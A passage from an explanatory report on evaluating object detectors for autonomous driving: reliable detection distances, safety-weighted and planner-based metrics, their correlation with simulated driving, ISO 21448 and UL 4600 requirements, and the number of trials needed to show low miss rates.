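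The team averaged the distance over many values of y₀ and p₀. These are the averages in metres for five general-purpose detectors, which they used without any extra training:

| Detector and object | Clear day | Rain, day | Rain, night | Rain, night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, car | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO, car | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead, car | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
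| YOLOX, car | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| GLIP, car | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| Deformable DETR, pedestrian | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO, pedestrian | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead, pedestrian | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX, pedestrian | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP, pedestrian | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

The five detectors' reliable distances were mostly longest in clear daylight, as expected. But on rainy nights, all five had a shorter reliable distance for the pedestrian with streetlights than without. Streetlights normally make a person easier to see, so this looks like an inverted profile.

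This evidence is weak, however. The five detectors processed the same few hundred images of one dummy on one track, so a single quirk, such as glare from the wet road, could have affected them all. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho whose "halo" effect made it more visible, and streetlights may have changed that effect.

Average reliable distance shows differences that average precision (AP) misses. For the car on a rainy night, DyHead had a slightly higher AP than GLIP (14.4% against 13.3%), but its average reliable distance was 22 metres, compared with 37 for GLIP.

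The definition has a serious gap for easy cases because it takes the greatest distance at which the detector passes, without requiring it to pass at every shorter distance. A detector that worked at 100 metres but failed at 10 would still score 100 metres. The averages also include lenient settings, so they aren't directly comparable with the 77 metres needed to stop.

### Do better detector scores mean better driving?

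A detector can score well overall and still miss a dangerous object. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a detector misses a single car approaching from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranges from 0.76 to 0.93, while a safety score based on the missed object falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles converge. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a metric that also penalises undetected objects that could be involved in a collision, and accounts for detection time.

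Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The three terms on the right increase as an object gets nearer, as its predicted path passes closer to the vehicle, and as the time until that closest point shortens. For example, κ_d = 1 − (d/D)², where d is the object's distance and D is a chosen maximum distance.

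With a maximum distance of 30 metres, a maximum passing distance of 20 metres and a maximum time of 8 seconds, a car 15 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 4 seconds has a weight of 0.996. A car that is 28 metres away and driving off has a weight of 0.13, so missing it counts about an eighth as much.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on nuScenes cars by this method, using 1,500 combinations of the three maximums. When a detection had to be within 0.5 metres of the true position, the ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 combinations. With a limit of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. The detector with the best AP may therefore not be the best at finding nearby and approaching cars.

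Most perception errors have minor consequences when measured by how much braking or steering they would require. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. They chose these thresholds by judgement and caution that their metrics can't replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

**Planner-based metrics** let a planning model decide which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on nuScenes to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They run the network once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, then add up the differences between the two predictions:

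PKL = Σ D_KL(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping when it receives the true objects. If a false detection in the lane changes these to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.15. If a false detection in a car park changes them only to 89% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0005.

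When Philion and colleagues removed the nearest or fastest cars from the detections, PKL rose but the nuScenes detection score hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of detection errors that were ranked differently by the two metrics. In 79% of 730 responses, the errors people judged more dangerous were those with the worse PKL score. Some participants seemed to misunderstand the task, and human opinion is only indirect evidence of what causes crashes.

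Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 models. They then ran each model with the same planner on 36 busy routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how closely each detection metric correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two displacement metrics measure how far detection errors move the planned path.

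| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary detection scores predicted driving well, and both planner-based metrics were worse at predicting collisions. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, which compares whole distributions of plans. With only 16 models, the small differences between metrics mean little. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval for the highest correlation with driving score would run from about 0.62 to 0.95. Including half-trained detectors probably also raised the correlations, because models that differ greatly in quality are easier to rank.

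Weighting average precision (AP) by the inverse of distance, so that near objects counted more, raised its correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. This is the most relevant result for easy cases. Near objects aren't always easy to see, but the result supports testing them separately.

Scores can also become too high to be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's overall score had a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive ranking, but its collision term alone reached only 0.45, partly because the methods scored close to the maximum on that term. Recall on easy cases has the same problem, since most detectors score so high that a small test can't separate them.

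Crashes are often too rare to show which perception system is safer. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) presents a method that uses a planner to decide where a detector should look. In 465 simulated runs, the method had 2 collisions that braking could have prevented, compared with 8 for the worst alternative. If the two were equally good, ten collisions would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. The paper presents the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety.

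### What the standards require, and how much testing it takes

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA's administrator used in his letter about emergency scenes. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must test the system in known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set and justified. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from those is acceptably low.

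Few scenarios are better known than a stopped car in plain view. A developer can treat this scenario as safe only with evidence that the system handles it. If a test showed that the system repeatedly missed the car, the scenario would move into the known hazardous group.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate, but it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. A developer that claims its cars reliably detect stopped vehicles has to support that claim in the safety case and explain why the test data represent the roads and conditions in which the cars will drive. Developers also need to keep checking such claims once the cars are in service.

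Showing that a miss rate is very low takes many trials. By Patel and Jung's formula, about 3,000 independent trials without a miss show only that the rate is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. To support the rate of 1 in 100,000 in the opening example, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a miss, or about 474,000 with one miss.

The detector would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 2.8 million to have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a miss.

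Detecting a decline takes even more data. Suppose an update doubles the miss rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The developer would need about 2.4 million encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same recordings and looking for negative flips would reduce this number.

A large fleet that drives two million miles a week and meets one suitable object every ten miles would need only about 11 days to record 300,000 encounters. Knowing what the system missed is harder, because people can't check every recording and an automated checker may share the detector's weaknesses.

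*Humans are very reliable agents*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that US drivers make about one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, assuming one fatal crash per 100 million miles and 100 decisions a mile. The essay calls this estimate rough, and a reader objects that a later decision can correct most bad ones. For the same reason, a detector doesn't need to be nearly that accurate in each frame. But the system as a whole has to be far more reliable than an ordinary benchmark can measure. Even a perfect score on 10,000 independent objects shows only that the miss rate is probably below 0.03%.

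### Are rare cases the bigger risk?

Many developers believe that most of the remaining risk comes from rare cases, and companies such as Motional and Mobileye base their data-collection methods on this belief. Koopman, a safety researcher, similarly argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that each kind of rare event may be too unusual to appear in the training data, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large.

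The arithmetic supports this view if cars fail often enough in rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens once in 10 million encounters. A fleet with a million encounters would meet about 100 such events. If its cars failed in 20% of them, that would be 20 failures, more than the 14.9 misses in the opening example. If they failed in 5%, there would be 5 failures, fewer than in that example.

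Easy cases could still be the better place to start. In the 20% example, each kind of rare event accounts for only 0.02 failures, so the developer would have to fix 495 kinds to prevent as many failures as eliminating the 9.9 easy misses would. If many easy misses share a cause, such as a systematic error in estimating distance, one correction might fix them all.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. A clearly visible pedestrian would be an edge case if developers had collected too few ordinary scenes. He adds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. This makes his claim that edge cases decide safety almost automatically true, and developers can't use it to choose between collecting more rare scenes and more simple ones.

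The developers' view is a stronger claim because it could be wrong. In the opening example, hard encounters account for most misses only if the easy miss rate is below about 1 in 198,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 593,000 independent easy encounters without a miss. A company could reasonably concentrate on hard cases if it had that evidence. Otherwise, it is assuming that its easy miss rate is already low enough.

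Koopman sees remote human assistants as essential for handling edge cases, but they can help only if the car detects that it needs help. He warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the perception system reports an empty lane with high confidence, that report gives the car no reason to request help. In the Austin school-bus case, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but the car could send the question only because it had detected the bus.
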